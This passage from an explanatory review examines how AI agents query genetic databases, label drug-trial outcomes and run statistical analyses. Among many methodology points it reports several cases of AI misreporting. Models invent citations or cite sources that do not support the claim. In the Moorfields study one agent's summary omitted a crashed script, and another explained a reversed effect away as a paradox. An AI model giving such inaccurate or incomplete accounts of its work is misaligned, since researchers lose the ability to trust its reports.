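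These are viral sequences, and human genetic databases have different filters and quirks, but the same approach has worked with Open Targets. Pistoia Alliance's *Natural language querying of biological databases with large language models* summarises a comparison of 21 ways to turn questions into Open Targets queries, using five models including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking a model to write the query without further help failed on nearly all the complex questions. Query templates written in advance reached 100%, but adapting them to each new database required substantial human work. The models in that study are now old, and a current one would probably write better queries unaided.

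Luebbert expects the accuracy advantage of fixed tools to shrink as models improve. Fixed tools would still have other advantages, because an agent that works out the retrieval from scratch each time is slower, costs more and is harder to audit.

Repeating a query two or three times is a quick way to detect unstable retrieval, but matching results can still be incomplete. An agent that always stops after 1,000 records will return the same results every time, so the record count is still necessary.

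Repeated runs should also use the same data, or a change in the database could look like a mistake by the agent. Kong and colleagues saved copies of their tables and published a checksum for each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. With a live database, the agent can at least record the release and date, which is called pinning the release. A pinned copy goes out of date, so a laboratory should rerun the query on the current release and check what changed before acting on the finding.

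### Does it help to use several agents?

GeneGPT was an early system that connected a language model to NCBI's databases by showing it worked examples of queries. It relied on OpenAI's Codex model, code-davinci-002, which was shut down in 2024, so nobody can now reproduce its results. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with openly available models and then designed a successor, OpenBioLLM, in which separate agents choose the tool, write the query and check the response. (An unrelated medical language model has the same name.)

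OpenBioLLM was tested on two sets of questions with known answers, GeneTuring and GeneHop. GeneTuring questions each require a single fact, such as the chromosome on which a gene lies. GeneHop questions require several lookups in a row, for example from a variant to its gene and then to the gene's function. OpenBioLLM averaged 0.849 out of 1 on the nine GeneTuring tasks and 0.830 on the three GeneHop tasks, where GeneGPT had scored only 0.50. OpenBioLLM matched or beat GeneGPT on 11 of the 12 tasks.

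Much of that improvement may come from the newer language model. In a pilot with ten questions per task, Chen and colleagues ran the old single-agent design with Qwen2.5-72B. It scored 0.89 on GeneTuring and 0.82 on GeneHop, about the same as the later multi-agent system, although the comparison is rough because the pilot was small. With Llama 3.1-70B, the same design scored 0.19 on GeneTuring. A published score therefore applies only to the combination of model and software tested, and a laboratory that changes either one has to test again.

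Some errors came from the query. When asked which chromosome carries the gene *RGS16*, Qwen left out the setting that sorts results by relevance. The system retrieved only the first five or ten results, so it could miss the right record.

In a more direct comparison on 20 September 2026, Kong and colleagues put 55 questions to their own system, Dingent, which passes work between several assistants, and to a single assistant with the same databases. Both used the model gpt-5.6-luna and answered each question three times. Dingent gave fully correct answers in 60% of attempts and the single assistant in 63%. The true difference could plausibly lie between 14 percentage points in the single assistant's favour and 8 in Dingent's. Dingent also exceeded its limits on calls and text more often, partly because the two programs enforced the limits differently.

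There is little evidence here that dividing the work among agents makes retrieval more accurate. Complete, fixed queries seem more likely to help. Dividing the work may still be worthwhile for speed, since OpenBioLLM cut waiting times by 40–50% compared with the single-agent design.

### When the effect allele is swapped

A GWAS result gives the effect of each copy of one allele, the effect allele. Suppose the allele at a position near gene X is either A or G, and each copy of G raises the risk of disease Y. Studies often record the effect as the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so that zero means no effect. In this example it is +0.12 per copy of G, an odds ratio of 1.13. A second study shows that G also raises the activity of X. Higher activity is therefore associated with higher risk, which is an argument for a drug that inhibits X.

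The disease file has a column headed "A1", which some programs use for the effect allele and others for the non-effect allele. If the agent guesses wrong, it assigns the +0.12 to A, which is equivalent to −0.12 for G.

| Reading of the disease file | G and the activity of X | Effect of G on disease Y | Drug the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | raises it | +0.12 | inhibitor |
| Alleles swapped | raises it | −0.12 | activator |

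The agent now recommends activating a target that should be inhibited. The p-value and standard error are the same in both rows, so a reviewer who checks only the strength of the evidence will miss the error.

The remedy is allele harmonisation, which means expressing every study's effects relative to the same allele. If one study reports +0.12 for G and the others use A, a program changes the label to A and the number to −0.12. Changing only one of these would reverse the reported direction of the effect, which is the error harmonisation is meant to prevent.

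DNA has two strands, on which A pairs with T and C with G. If two laboratories read opposite strands, one will report an A/G variant as T/C, and a program can recognise the mismatch. An A/T variant needs extra care because it becomes T/A, which contains the same two letters. If A has a frequency of 20% in one study and 80% in the other, and both enrolled people of similar ancestry, the laboratories probably read different strands. When both frequencies are close to 50%, they can't show whether the strands differ, and it is usually safest to leave the variant out.

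Running a variant with a known effect through the same code also helps. Variants that disable the gene *PCSK9* lower LDL cholesterol, and so do drugs that inhibit its protein. If the agent's analysis gives the opposite result, there is an error in how it handled the alleles, and its recommendation about gene X should wait.

### From the variant to the gene

Suppose the identifiers and alleles are all correct. The variant lies near X, but X may still not be the gene responsible.

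People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that are close together tend to occur together. This correlation is called linkage disequilibrium. Imagine 100 copies of a chromosome. A causal variant, which really does affect disease Y, is on 50 of them. A harmless marker is also on 50, and 45 chromosomes carry both. The causal variant is therefore present on 90% of the chromosomes with the marker but on only 10% of those without it. If the causal variant has an effect of 0.12, the marker will appear to have one too:

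0.12 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.096

A marker variant can be associated with a disease without contributing to it. Chance could even give the marker a smaller p-value than the causal variant, and if the study didn't measure the causal variant, the marker may be the only signal in the results. An agent that picks the variant with the smallest p-value and then the gene closest to it is guessing both that the variant is causal and that it acts through that gene.

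The second guess can be wrong even if the first is right. Many disease-associated variants lie outside the parts of genes that encode proteins and change how active a gene is, sometimes from far away. Variants within the gene *FTO*, for example, are associated with obesity, but experiments suggest that they act at least partly through *IRX3*, about half a million bases away. A company that targeted the protein made by *FTO* because the variants lie within that gene might have chosen the wrong target.

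An agent should list the candidate genes in the region around a variant and state what connects the variant to each. Closeness to the variant is weak evidence on its own. A study showing that the variant changes a gene's activity in a tissue involved in the disease is better evidence, but the change in gene activity and the change in disease risk could come from two different, correlated variants. A statistical test called colocalisation examines this possibility.

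If a variant breaks the protein encoded by X, there is much less doubt about which gene is involved. But the agent still has to judge whether the variant causes disease, and laboratories may disagree about this.

### Judging conflicting evidence

Suppose one laboratory classified a variant as pathogenic in 2016, and two others classified it as uncertain in 2024. ClinVar's summary will show the conflict, but an agent that reads only the first submission will report "pathogenic". A majority vote is also unreliable, because the two later laboratories may have relied on the same paper. The agent should keep every submission with its date, condition, review status and stated evidence. If the conflict affects the choice of target, a qualified person has to read that evidence.

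*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested how well eight language models could do the reading, comparing their answers with the judgements of ClinGen, a US-funded programme in which expert panels evaluate genes and variants. Zou is also the senior developer of the Virtual Biotech. The experts attach codes to each piece of evidence. BS3, for instance, means that well-established laboratory studies show no damage to the protein, which is strong evidence that a variant is harmless.

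In the first task, with 205 test cases, a model received a paper, a variant, a disease and the panel's rules, and had to choose the right code. In the second, with 242 cases, the model received the code and had to decide whether the paper met its requirements. In the third, with 336 cases, the model had to identify the experiments that link a gene to a disease and score the strength of each.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better at finding the relevant evidence but worse at telling weak evidence from strong. The older GPT-4o scored highest on the second task. A single accuracy figure for that task can mislead, because the experts' answer was "not met" in 167 of the full set of 286 cases, and a program that always gave that answer would be right 58% of the time. Queen and colleagues reported the results for "met"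 and "not met" separately, which would reveal a program that did this.

The models often misread or invented results even when they chose the correct category. For gene X, these errors matter more than the score, because an agent could correctly label a paper as evidence of harm but describe an experiment that never took place, and a scientist might design the next study around that experiment.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the test supplied the right paper each time, whereas a working agent first has to find it. Agents that can search are also harder to test, because they might look up ClinGen's public verdicts. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes one precaution, in which a language model audited the full log of each run for information taken from the reference database.

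### From the gene to the drug

A gene can give rise to several forms of a protein, and a drug may act on only one. For example, cells switch some proteins on by attaching a phosphate group. Singh and colleagues found that one search tool could not distinguish a protein from its modified form. Evidence about the active form can therefore be linked to every form of the protein.

The agent also has to find out what the drug does. *TogoMCP*, a connector between agents and biological databases, illustrates its method with a request for compounds that bind to the human protein TP53. A compound that binds to a protein may inhibit it, activate it or have no useful effect. If the agent lists every compound that binds to a protein as an inhibitor, its links between genes and drugs will be unreliable even if it handled the alleles carefully.

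Drug names also change during development. Sildenafil, sold as Viagra, was first called UK-92,480. A search for only the later names could miss early trials, including those that failed, so the agent should collect a drug's company codes, generic name and brand names before it searches trial records.

### Counting one study twice

An agent that finds support for target X in the GWAS Catalog, Open Targets and a paper may have found the same study three times. Counting that study more than once can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose the odds that X is a good target were 1 to 10 before the study, and the study makes them five times higher. The odds are now 5 to 10, a probability of 33%. If the agent counts the study again as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by five again and gets 25 to 10, or 71%, even though it has no new evidence.

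To prevent this, the agent needs to record where each item came from. *BioInsight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a system that interprets lists of disease-related proteins. It stores every paper its search agent retains with the query that found it and, where available, the paper's PubMed identifier, a unique number. A program can merge items that share an identifier. The neuroscience search removed duplicates in a similar way, reducing 35,410 filtered abstracts to 33,149.

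Matching identifiers will miss some overlap between studies. Genetic studies often add new participants to those from earlier studies, so a 2024 paper with a different identifier may include everyone from a 2019 paper. The agent should also compare the cohorts (the groups of people studied). If 80,000 of the 100,000 participants in the later study were already in the earlier one, the later result mostly repeats the same evidence, and only the 20,000 new participants can provide an independent test.

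## Extracting results from trials and papers

After an agent finds a drug's trials, it has to record how each one ended. For a large comparison, it reduces every trial to an outcome label such as "met its primary endpoint". The Virtual Biotech's comparison of drug targets depends partly on tens of thousands of these labels.

### From record to label

When a trial's registry entry has no results, the agent has to find a paper or press release about the same trial. The surest link is the registration number, which papers often print in the abstract. Press releases frequently leave it out, so the agent has to match the drug, the dose and the number of patients instead. If a company ran two similar trials, the agent may attach the result of one to the other.

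Several groups have tried to do this matching in advance. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a search platform that brings registry entries and papers together. *TrialPanorama* (2025) describes a database that covers several registries and the literature. Ordinary programs parse the registry records, and a language model extracts the primary endpoints from papers. This approach is sensible because registry records have fixed field names, which papers lack.

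Agents still miss many trials when they have to search for them. *DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the system of the same name could find newer trials that belonged in published reviews, given each review's question and entry criteria. Running on GPT-5, the system put at least one correct trial among its top thirty suggestions for 90% of the reviews, but those suggestions covered only 44% of the trials it should have found. Biomni, with the same model, found 30%. DeepEvidence was much better at answering questions about trial evidence, scoring 96% on a separate test.

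Next, the agent identifies the primary endpoint, including the measure, the time point and the comparison, for example "first hospital admission within 12 months, X inhibitor against placebo". If a trial has two primary endpoints, the agent must also find out whether the drug had to succeed on both or on at least one.

The agent decides whether a trial met its endpoint by comparing the result with the criterion the researchers set beforehand. For example, if the hazard ratio for admission is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.94, the trial met its endpoint because the interval excludes 1, the value that means no difference. A smaller trial with the same hazard ratio and an interval from 0.54 to 1.04 did not meet its endpoint, because that interval includes 1.

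An agent that applies the usual cut-off of p = 0.05 to every trial can record the wrong result. If the researchers divided the 0.05 equally between two primary endpoints, a p-value of 0.03 does not meet the 0.025 threshold for either one. A non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is acceptably close to an existing one, can succeed without showing a difference. If the researchers agreed to accept a hazard ratio of up to 1.30, a result of 1.05 with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.22 is a success because the upper limit is below 1.30. An agent that looks only for a significant difference will record it as a failure.

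When extracting adverse events from a registry table, an agent shouldn't add the rows together, because some patients may have had more than one event. If 30 of 200 patients had nausea and 25 had headaches, the number with either could be anywhere from 30 to 55. Sponsors can also leave out less serious events that affected fewer than 5% of patients, so a trial that lists every event can look more dangerous than one that lists only the common ones. Any comparison of adverse events across thousands of trials, including the Virtual Biotech's, has to account for this difference in reporting.

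### Trials that do not fit the label

Researchers sometimes change the primary endpoint. For example, the X inhibitor trial might begin with hospital admission as its endpoint, but the paper might present an improvement in symptoms as the main result. Such a change can be legitimate if it was made before anyone saw the data, but a later change may make a failed trial look successful. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions of each entry, so an agent can compare the paper with the version from before the trial started. This problem is common even in leading journals. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five of them and found that, on average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes specified in advance.

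Early stopping is harder to label. The registry status "terminated" covers trials that stopped because the drug was harmful, the drug wasn't working, too few patients enrolled or the company ran out of money. Sponsors give the reason in a free-text field, where "business decision" could mean any of these. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the Virtual Biotech on a terminated ulcerative colitis trial. On the project website, they refer to the drug's "limited efficacy", which the status alone would not have shown.

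It is better to give terminated trials their own label, "stopped before the endpoint could be assessed", and to run the comparison with and without them. Counting them all as failures would treat trials stopped for financial reasons as evidence against the target, while leaving them all out would exclude some drugs that did fail.

The real reason a company stopped developing a drug is often in its internal files. In *From Archives to Decisions*, Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) built DiscoVerse, a system of agents that searches the archives of Roche, the drug company where they work. They tested it on 15,762 documents covering 180 molecules, with roughly 10,000 pages per molecule. Experts who reviewed its explanations of why Roche had stopped developing particular drugs found them faithful to the linked sources. An outside agent has no access to such files, so it should be able to answer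 "unknown".

A press release may be the only account of a recent trial, and companies write press releases with investors in mind. In October 2025 BioWorld reported that nimacimab, an obesity drug from Skye Bioscience, had missed its primary endpoint in a 26-week trial. Patients who took it alone did not lose significantly more weight than those on placebo. Skye's executives said the findings gave them a clear direction for moving forward, but the company's shares fell 60%. Some researchers have used share prices and the tone of headlines to guess outcomes for trials with no published results. The share price would have suggested the correct label for this trial, but the executives' comments would not.

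Claims about subgroups cause similar problems. If the X inhibitor fails overall but seems to help women over 60, the press release may lead with that result. The correct label is still "primary endpoint not met", unless the researchers had made that subgroup part of the primary analysis before the trial. An agent can record the subgroup result in a separate field, in case it is worth testing in a later trial. Even investors can be sceptical of subgroup claims. In September 2026, BioWorld reported that they had balked at a subgroup analysis from a mid-stage lupus trial by the company Alumis.

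Finally, some trials have no public result. Paying for a commercial database doesn't solve this. Citeline (2026), a company that sells trial data, cautions that its annual count depends on what sponsors disclose. It adds that the 2025 US government shutdown reportedly delayed postings to ClinicalTrials.gov and may have affected its figures for the end of that year. An agent that searched in January 2026 could therefore have found nothing for a trial whose results had been submitted but not yet posted. The agent should label such trials "no result found" and give the date of the search.

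### Measured accuracy

Most tests of extraction come from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the studies on a question by a set method and combine their results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* covers four commercial models available around the end of 2025. Each extracted 22 items from each of 91 papers about AI and brain scans, and the answers that experts had agreed on served as the reference standard. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the experts on 56.4% of items, Sonar Pro on 52.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 51.3% and GPT 5.2 on 46.5%. The averages conceal a steep drop as the items get harder:

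| Kind of item | Exact matches, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Simple categories | 88.9–92.9% |
| Text of medium complexity | 47.0–63.3% |
| Clinical judgement, or facts spread over several sections | 2.7–15.5% |

The most common error was putting an item in the wrong category. Exact matching is also a harsh test. All four models scored 0% on each paper's main performance figure because they expressed it differently from the reference, though a person might well have accepted some of those answers.

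The same pattern probably applies to outcome labels, although the percentages don't carry over directly because these papers were not drug trials. Labelling a trial is simple when the abstract states plainly that the drug reduced admissions, the primary endpoint. It is harder when the endpoint changed halfway through the trial, because the agent has to combine the registry history, the methods section and a table. A good average score can therefore hide a high error rate in the trials where the label is in doubt.

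A perfect accuracy score may reflect an easy test. In a letter published this month, *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, Mayo Clinic researchers Challener and O'Horo (2026) criticised a trial that had reported 100% accuracy for OpenAI's o3. The model had received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as theme, time and place, none of which was an effect size or a number of patients. They argue that the perfect score mostly concerned bibliographic information. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* lists other weaknesses of earlier studies, including small datasets, single runs and language models that graded their own answers.

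DiscoVerse made a different kind of error, returning wrong items more often than it missed right ones. On seven test questions about Roche's 180 molecules, its recall was at least 0.99, so it found nearly everything it should have. Its precision was between 0.71 and 0.91, so 9% to 29% of the items it returned for each question were wrong. This balance works well for a scientist who will read the sources, since deleting a false item is easier than noticing a missing one, but it would work badly for an automatic analysis that counts every item.

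People also make extraction errors. According to *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, a check of 201 systematic reviews of adverse events found at least one extraction error in 85.1% of the reviews and 66.8% of the meta-analyses, the pooled calculations within them. These figures can't be compared directly with the models' scores because they count whole reviews and meta-analyses rather than single items. A team that gets each item right 98% of the time still has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 items. A fair comparison would test people and agents on the same items.

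The human judgments that models are compared against can also be uncertain. Reviewers judge each trial's risk of bias, for example from patients who dropped out. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* that even experts do this inconsistently. They tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 between March and May 2025. A similar study of 29 trials by Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, appeared in September 2026, though its testing had ended in February 2025.

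Neither the preprint's abstract nor the project website gives an accuracy figure for the Virtual Biotech's labels. To interpret the associations, a reader would need to know how often the labels matched expert readings of the same trials, and whether that rate was the same for both kinds of target.

### What wrong labels do to a comparison

An agent's sensitivity is the share of successful trials that it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed trials that it labels as failures. If both are 90%, the agent mislabels 10% of the trials in each group.

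In a hypothetical set of 1,000 trials of drugs with cell-type-specific targets, 300 succeed. The agent labels 270 of those as successes, but it also mislabels 70 of the 700 failures as successes, for a total of 340, or 34%. In a second set of 1,000 trials of drugs with broad targets, 200 succeed. The agent correctly labels 180 of those and mislabels 80 of the 800 failures, for a total of 260, or 26%. The true relative risk is 1.5, but the relative risk calculated from the agent's labels is 1.31.

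In this case the errors make a real difference look smaller. Unequal errors can also create one from nothing. Suppose 20% of trials succeed in both groups and sensitivity is 90% in both, but specificity is 85% for specific targets and 95% for broad ones:

| | Specific targets | Broad targets | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success, first example | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |
| Labelled success, equal errors | 34% | 26% | 1.31 |
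| True success, second example | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Labelled success, unequal errors | 30% | 22% | 1.36 |

The false relative risk of 1.36 is about the size that would interest a drug company. Nobody has shown that the Virtual Biotech's agents had different error rates for different groups of drugs, but they could have. If small companies developed more of the drugs with specific targets and announced failures in upbeat press releases, the agents would mistake more failures for successes in that group, which would lower specificity.

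Using 50,000 trials instead of 2,000 would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.36, making the false result look more certain.

If experts relabel a sample from each group, they can estimate the error rates and correct for them:

true success = (labelled success + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first group in the first example, this gives (0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30, the correct figure. In the second example, the correction works only if the experts estimate specificity separately for each group, because a single average of 90% would leave the two groups looking different.

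### False citations, retractions and missing papers

An agent can also cite a paper that does not exist. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 citations (20%) were made up. Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI, the code that identifies a paper. GPT-4o is an old model, and an agent that retrieves papers from a database should invent fewer. A program can also check each citation by looking up its identifier and comparing the title found with the one cited.

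A mismatched citation, where the paper is real but does not support the claim, is harder to catch because the link and identifier can both be correct. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. In the X inhibitor example, an agent could cite the trial's paper for a reduction in deaths when the trial had measured only admissions.

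Some papers are no longer valid evidence because the journal has retracted them. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or the relevant error. Retracted trials can change medical conclusions. When Xu and colleagues (2025, *BMJ*) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without their retracted trials, the direction of the combined effect changed in 8.4% of them, and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Agents should therefore check every paper against a list of retractions when they extract its results, and again before anyone uses them, in case the journal has retracted the paper since.

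Checking individual papers cannot reveal trials that researchers never published. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in FDA files with the published literature. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 remained unpublished, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only three appeared as clearly negative. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) therefore seemed positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files.

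Reporting laws have since become stricter, so the gap may be smaller today. An agent should still start from a list of registered trials, as the Virtual Biotech's agents did, and look for each trial's results, because a search that starts from papers cannot show which trials are missing.

### Checks on extraction

In double extraction, two reviewers extract the same data separately and then compare their answers. Two agents can do this cheaply. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of the field, puts the accuracy of a single model at about 80% and cites 94% for answers on which GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3-Opus agreed. Both models are now well out of date, but the 6% of agreed answers that were wrong show a limit of this method. If the models had made their mistakes independently, they would seldom have given the same wrong answer to an open question, so they probably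 misread some passages in the same way. Comparing answers is a good way to find the cases a person needs to check, but the answers that match can still be wrong.

Running one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* tested a system based on Llama 3-70B by repeating the same extraction ten times and calculating the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Like repeating a database query, this detects inconsistent answers but not a mistake the agent makes every time.

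A second check is to make the agent copy the passage that supports each label. An ordinary program can confirm that those words occur in the document, which rules out an invented quotation. A person can then judge the label without reading the whole paper. However, an accurate quotation may still concern the wrong endpoint or a subgroup. It helps to require two passages, one that defines the primary endpoint and one that gives its result. Numbers in figures and scanned tables are harder to check because there may be no text to match.

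The agent can also compare the paper with the registry. A program can flag differences in the number of patients, the primary endpoint or the time point, which would catch many changed endpoints and mismatched trials. The comparison won't help when the registry has no results. Even when the registry and the paper agree, both may contain the same error, since the sponsor often supplies the data for both.

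In a brief on a meeting about AI in clinical development, the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2026) classes uses that directly affect how endpoints are determined as high-risk and calls for rigorous analytic and clinical validation. It also accepts that reviewing every output is not feasible at scale and suggests sending people the riskiest and most uncertain cases. This leaves out labels that an agent gets wrong with confidence, so reviewers also need a random sample of the unflagged cases.

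Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, has stricter rules. At least two people must extract outcome data independently, and reviewers must look for retraction notices. In a 2025 joint position statement, Cochrane and three other evidence-synthesis bodies (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) said reviewers may use AI under human oversight if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. The statement's reporting template includes the tool's name, version and date of use.

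The statement sets no minimum accuracy, so review teams have to justify each use with evidence for that task. After a small test, a team could reasonably let an agent record where a trial took place, but still have two people decide whether the trial met its primary endpoint. These rules apply to the organisations' own reviews. A laboratory that uses an agent to choose a drug target does not have to follow them, though its labels can be wrong in the same ways.

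## Writing and running the statistical analysis

Suppose a hospital lets an agent analyse its patient records to find out whether people with disease Y who carry the variant near gene X go longer before they need a hospital admission. The agent writes a program, runs it and reports a hazard ratio of 0.80. Whether this figure answers the hospital's question depends on decisions in the program that the agent may not report.

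### From the plan to the conclusion

The work should begin with a statistical analysis plan (SAP), a written statement, made before the analysis, of the cohort, variables, models and reporting. In this example, the plan might include adults with at least 30 days of follow-up, make first admission the outcome and adjust for age and sex. The agent turns the plan into code. A filter selects the patients, and a model formula lists the outcome and the variables that might explain it:

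time to first admission ~ carrier status + age + sex

Statistical software fits this formula to the selected patients and prints the estimates, which the agent then puts into words.

A program stops with an error only when the computer can't carry out an instruction. If the code refers to a missing column, it crashes, and the agent can read the error message and fix the problem. But if a filter meant to keep patients with at least 30 days of follow-up keeps only those with more than 30, the program runs normally and drops everyone with exactly 30. If the agent mixes up the codes for carriers and non-carriers, the hazard ratio of 0.80 becomes 1.25 and a protective variant looks harmful, as with a swapped effect allele.

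Some agents repair their own code until it runs, but this can miss errors that don't stop the code from running. Corpas and colleagues give the example of AutoBA, which analyses genomic data, and note that evaluations still found analyses with critical steps missing or with tools that didn't suit the data.

### The Moorfields study

Finding such errors requires a trustworthy analysis to compare the agent's work with. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a study that Fu had published in 2021 together with its data and code. It followed 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated with a series of injections for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The study measured how long eyes took to reach good vision (70 letters on a standard chart), how long good vision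 lasted, and how long vision took to fall to 35 letters or fewer.

The team ran the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three modes between February and July 2026. Chat was an ordinary conversation, Code could write and run programs on the researcher's computer, and Cowork had the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The team also used three levels of guidance, giving the agent one of the following: the data alone, with a request for two research questions; the three outcomes, with a request to write a plan and carry it out; or a complete plan to carry out. Each combination of mode and guidance was repeated three times, making 27 runs, 18 of which involved a statistical analysis.

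Two graders rated the research questions 4.2 out of 5 for importance on average, but only 3.0 for novelty. The methods in all nine plans were suitable and included Cox regression, which estimates hazard ratios while adjusting for other variables. In the 17 analyses that finished, the median time to good vision was always 2.03 or 2.04 years, and the figures in the written results nearly always matched the program's output.

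The cohorts were less reliable. The analysis of time to good vision should have included 5,978 eyes, but all six Chat and Code runs that drafted their own plan included 5,794. They used a strict inequality (such as > where the original had ≥), which dropped 184 eyes each time. One of the three Cowork runs at this level also included 5,794. A complete plan largely solved the problem. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run with such a plan had the right cohort, although their results table lists one with 5,809.

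Losing 3% of the eyes hardly changed the estimates. Five of the six runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for each extra letter of vision at the start of treatment. That is equivalent to 1.436 for every five letters, close to the published 1.434, so a reader who compared only the main results would have missed the mistake. The same mistake could do more damage elsewhere, because patients on a boundary often have something in common. If a clinic sees everyone with disease Y on day 30 and admits the sickest that day, a filter for more than 30 days would remove exactly those patients.

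A different error appeared in the runs with a complete plan. The plan excluded the number of injections from the model and gave the reason, but all eight completed runs included it. Doctors may give more injections to eyes whose disease is still active, so the number partly reflects how well treatment is working, and adjusting for it can distort the effect of other variables. The hazard ratio for starting vision fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of the runs but stayed close to 1.43 in the other four, so a run could give an accurate estimate even when its formula didn't follow the plan.

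One of these runs, in Cowork mode, also used Python instead of R, the language of the original analysis. To handle a quantity that changes over time, such as the number of injections, a program divides each eye's follow-up into intervals and gives each interval a row. This run had 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the original analysis. Its concordance, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was also higher, at 0.867 compared with 0.749. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra rows. If software treats each row as a separate eye, for example, it counts an eye with many intervals many times. Errors that make a model look better are especially easy to miss because few people investigate a good score.

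The same run got the direction of an effect wrong. Its results linked better starting vision to a shorter period of good vision. The agent called this paradoxical but explained it confidently instead of looking for a mistake. In another run, the agent concluded that the drug aflibercept was better at restoring good vision, although the original study had found no such difference. Of the 17 written summaries, 8 were fully satisfactory, 7 had minor issues and the 2 from these runs had more serious ones.

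Wu and colleagues sorted the errors by the stage at which they arose and suggested a safeguard for each:

| Stage | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | The plan said that injection count "may be used", which left the choice open | Give firm instructions |
| Turning the plan into code | 184 eyes lost; an excluded variable in the formula | State exact boundaries and compare the formula with the plan |
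| Reporting the output | A script crashed, and the summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning it | Match the summary to the log of the reported script |
| Interpreting the results | A reversed effect explained as a paradox | Have a clinician check the direction and plausibility of each effect |

### Why agreement between runs proves little

Repeated analyses can all contain the same mistake, just as repeated database queries and extractions can. If each of the six Chat and Code runs had an independent one-in-five chance of using the wrong inequality, all six would use it only about once in 16,000 tries. The errors much more likely had a common cause, such as the model's tendency to write the same line of code when the instructions don't specify the boundary, so further runs would probably have produced 5,794 again.

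Of the nine runs that drafted their own plan, seven included 5,794 eyes and two included the correct 5,978, so a majority vote would have made things worse by selecting the wrong count. The disagreement between runs was useful because it would have given a person a reason to look at the filter.

The model may even have had access to the right number. When Wu and colleagues questioned it without giving it any files, it gave the published cohort size of 5,978, perhaps with the help of a web search, but not the structure of the dataset or the original code. They take this as evidence that the agent carried out the analyses instead of reciting the paper. It also means that access to a published result doesn't ensure that an agent will detect a conflict with its own result.

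### Good plans and bad code

Judging by the Moorfields results, a person needs to check the agent's code as well as its plan, although approving the plan alone would save a lot of work. In one Cowork run, the plan was the most detailed of the nine and excluded injection count from the model, but the code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. In a Chat run, the plan was precise and treated vision as a number, in steps of five letters, but the code divided vision into categories and crashed. The run with the least specific plan had the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427, very close to the published one.

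Nine runs are too few to show that better plans don't lead to better code, and the complete plans did help with the cohort. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model may write plans and code through separate processes, or may lose track of the plan in a long session. They also suspect that models are better at reproducing what a plan includes than at leaving something out. That would explain why the agent divided follow-up as the plan did but ignored the instruction to exclude a variable.

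### What the comparison can support

The study tested one agent on one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Real hospital records have duplicate visits, impossible dates and missing values, so the agent would probably do worse on them. A note to the results table calls the injection count a required variable, but the text says the plan excluded it.

The original analysis had faults of its own. Cox regression normally assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up, but several important variables violated this assumption. The original code also treated a patient's two eyes as independent, which usually makes the results look more certain than they are. A run that matched the published figures therefore followed the original analysis but was not necessarily correct.

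The agent repeated these faults. It mentioned the assumption of constant hazard ratios in only one run and tested it in none. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic tests, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs.

Wu and colleagues also propose a way to test future agents. A hospital would choose a dataset with a validated analysis, test the agent with different amounts of guidance, and score each stage separately, so that errors in the code aren't missed because the plan is good. Reviewers would compare the code with the plan, a clinician would check the conclusions, and the list of known errors would become a checklist for the next model. Wu and colleagues recommend using unpublished data, because a public dataset and its results may already be in a model's training data.

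### Prediction contests

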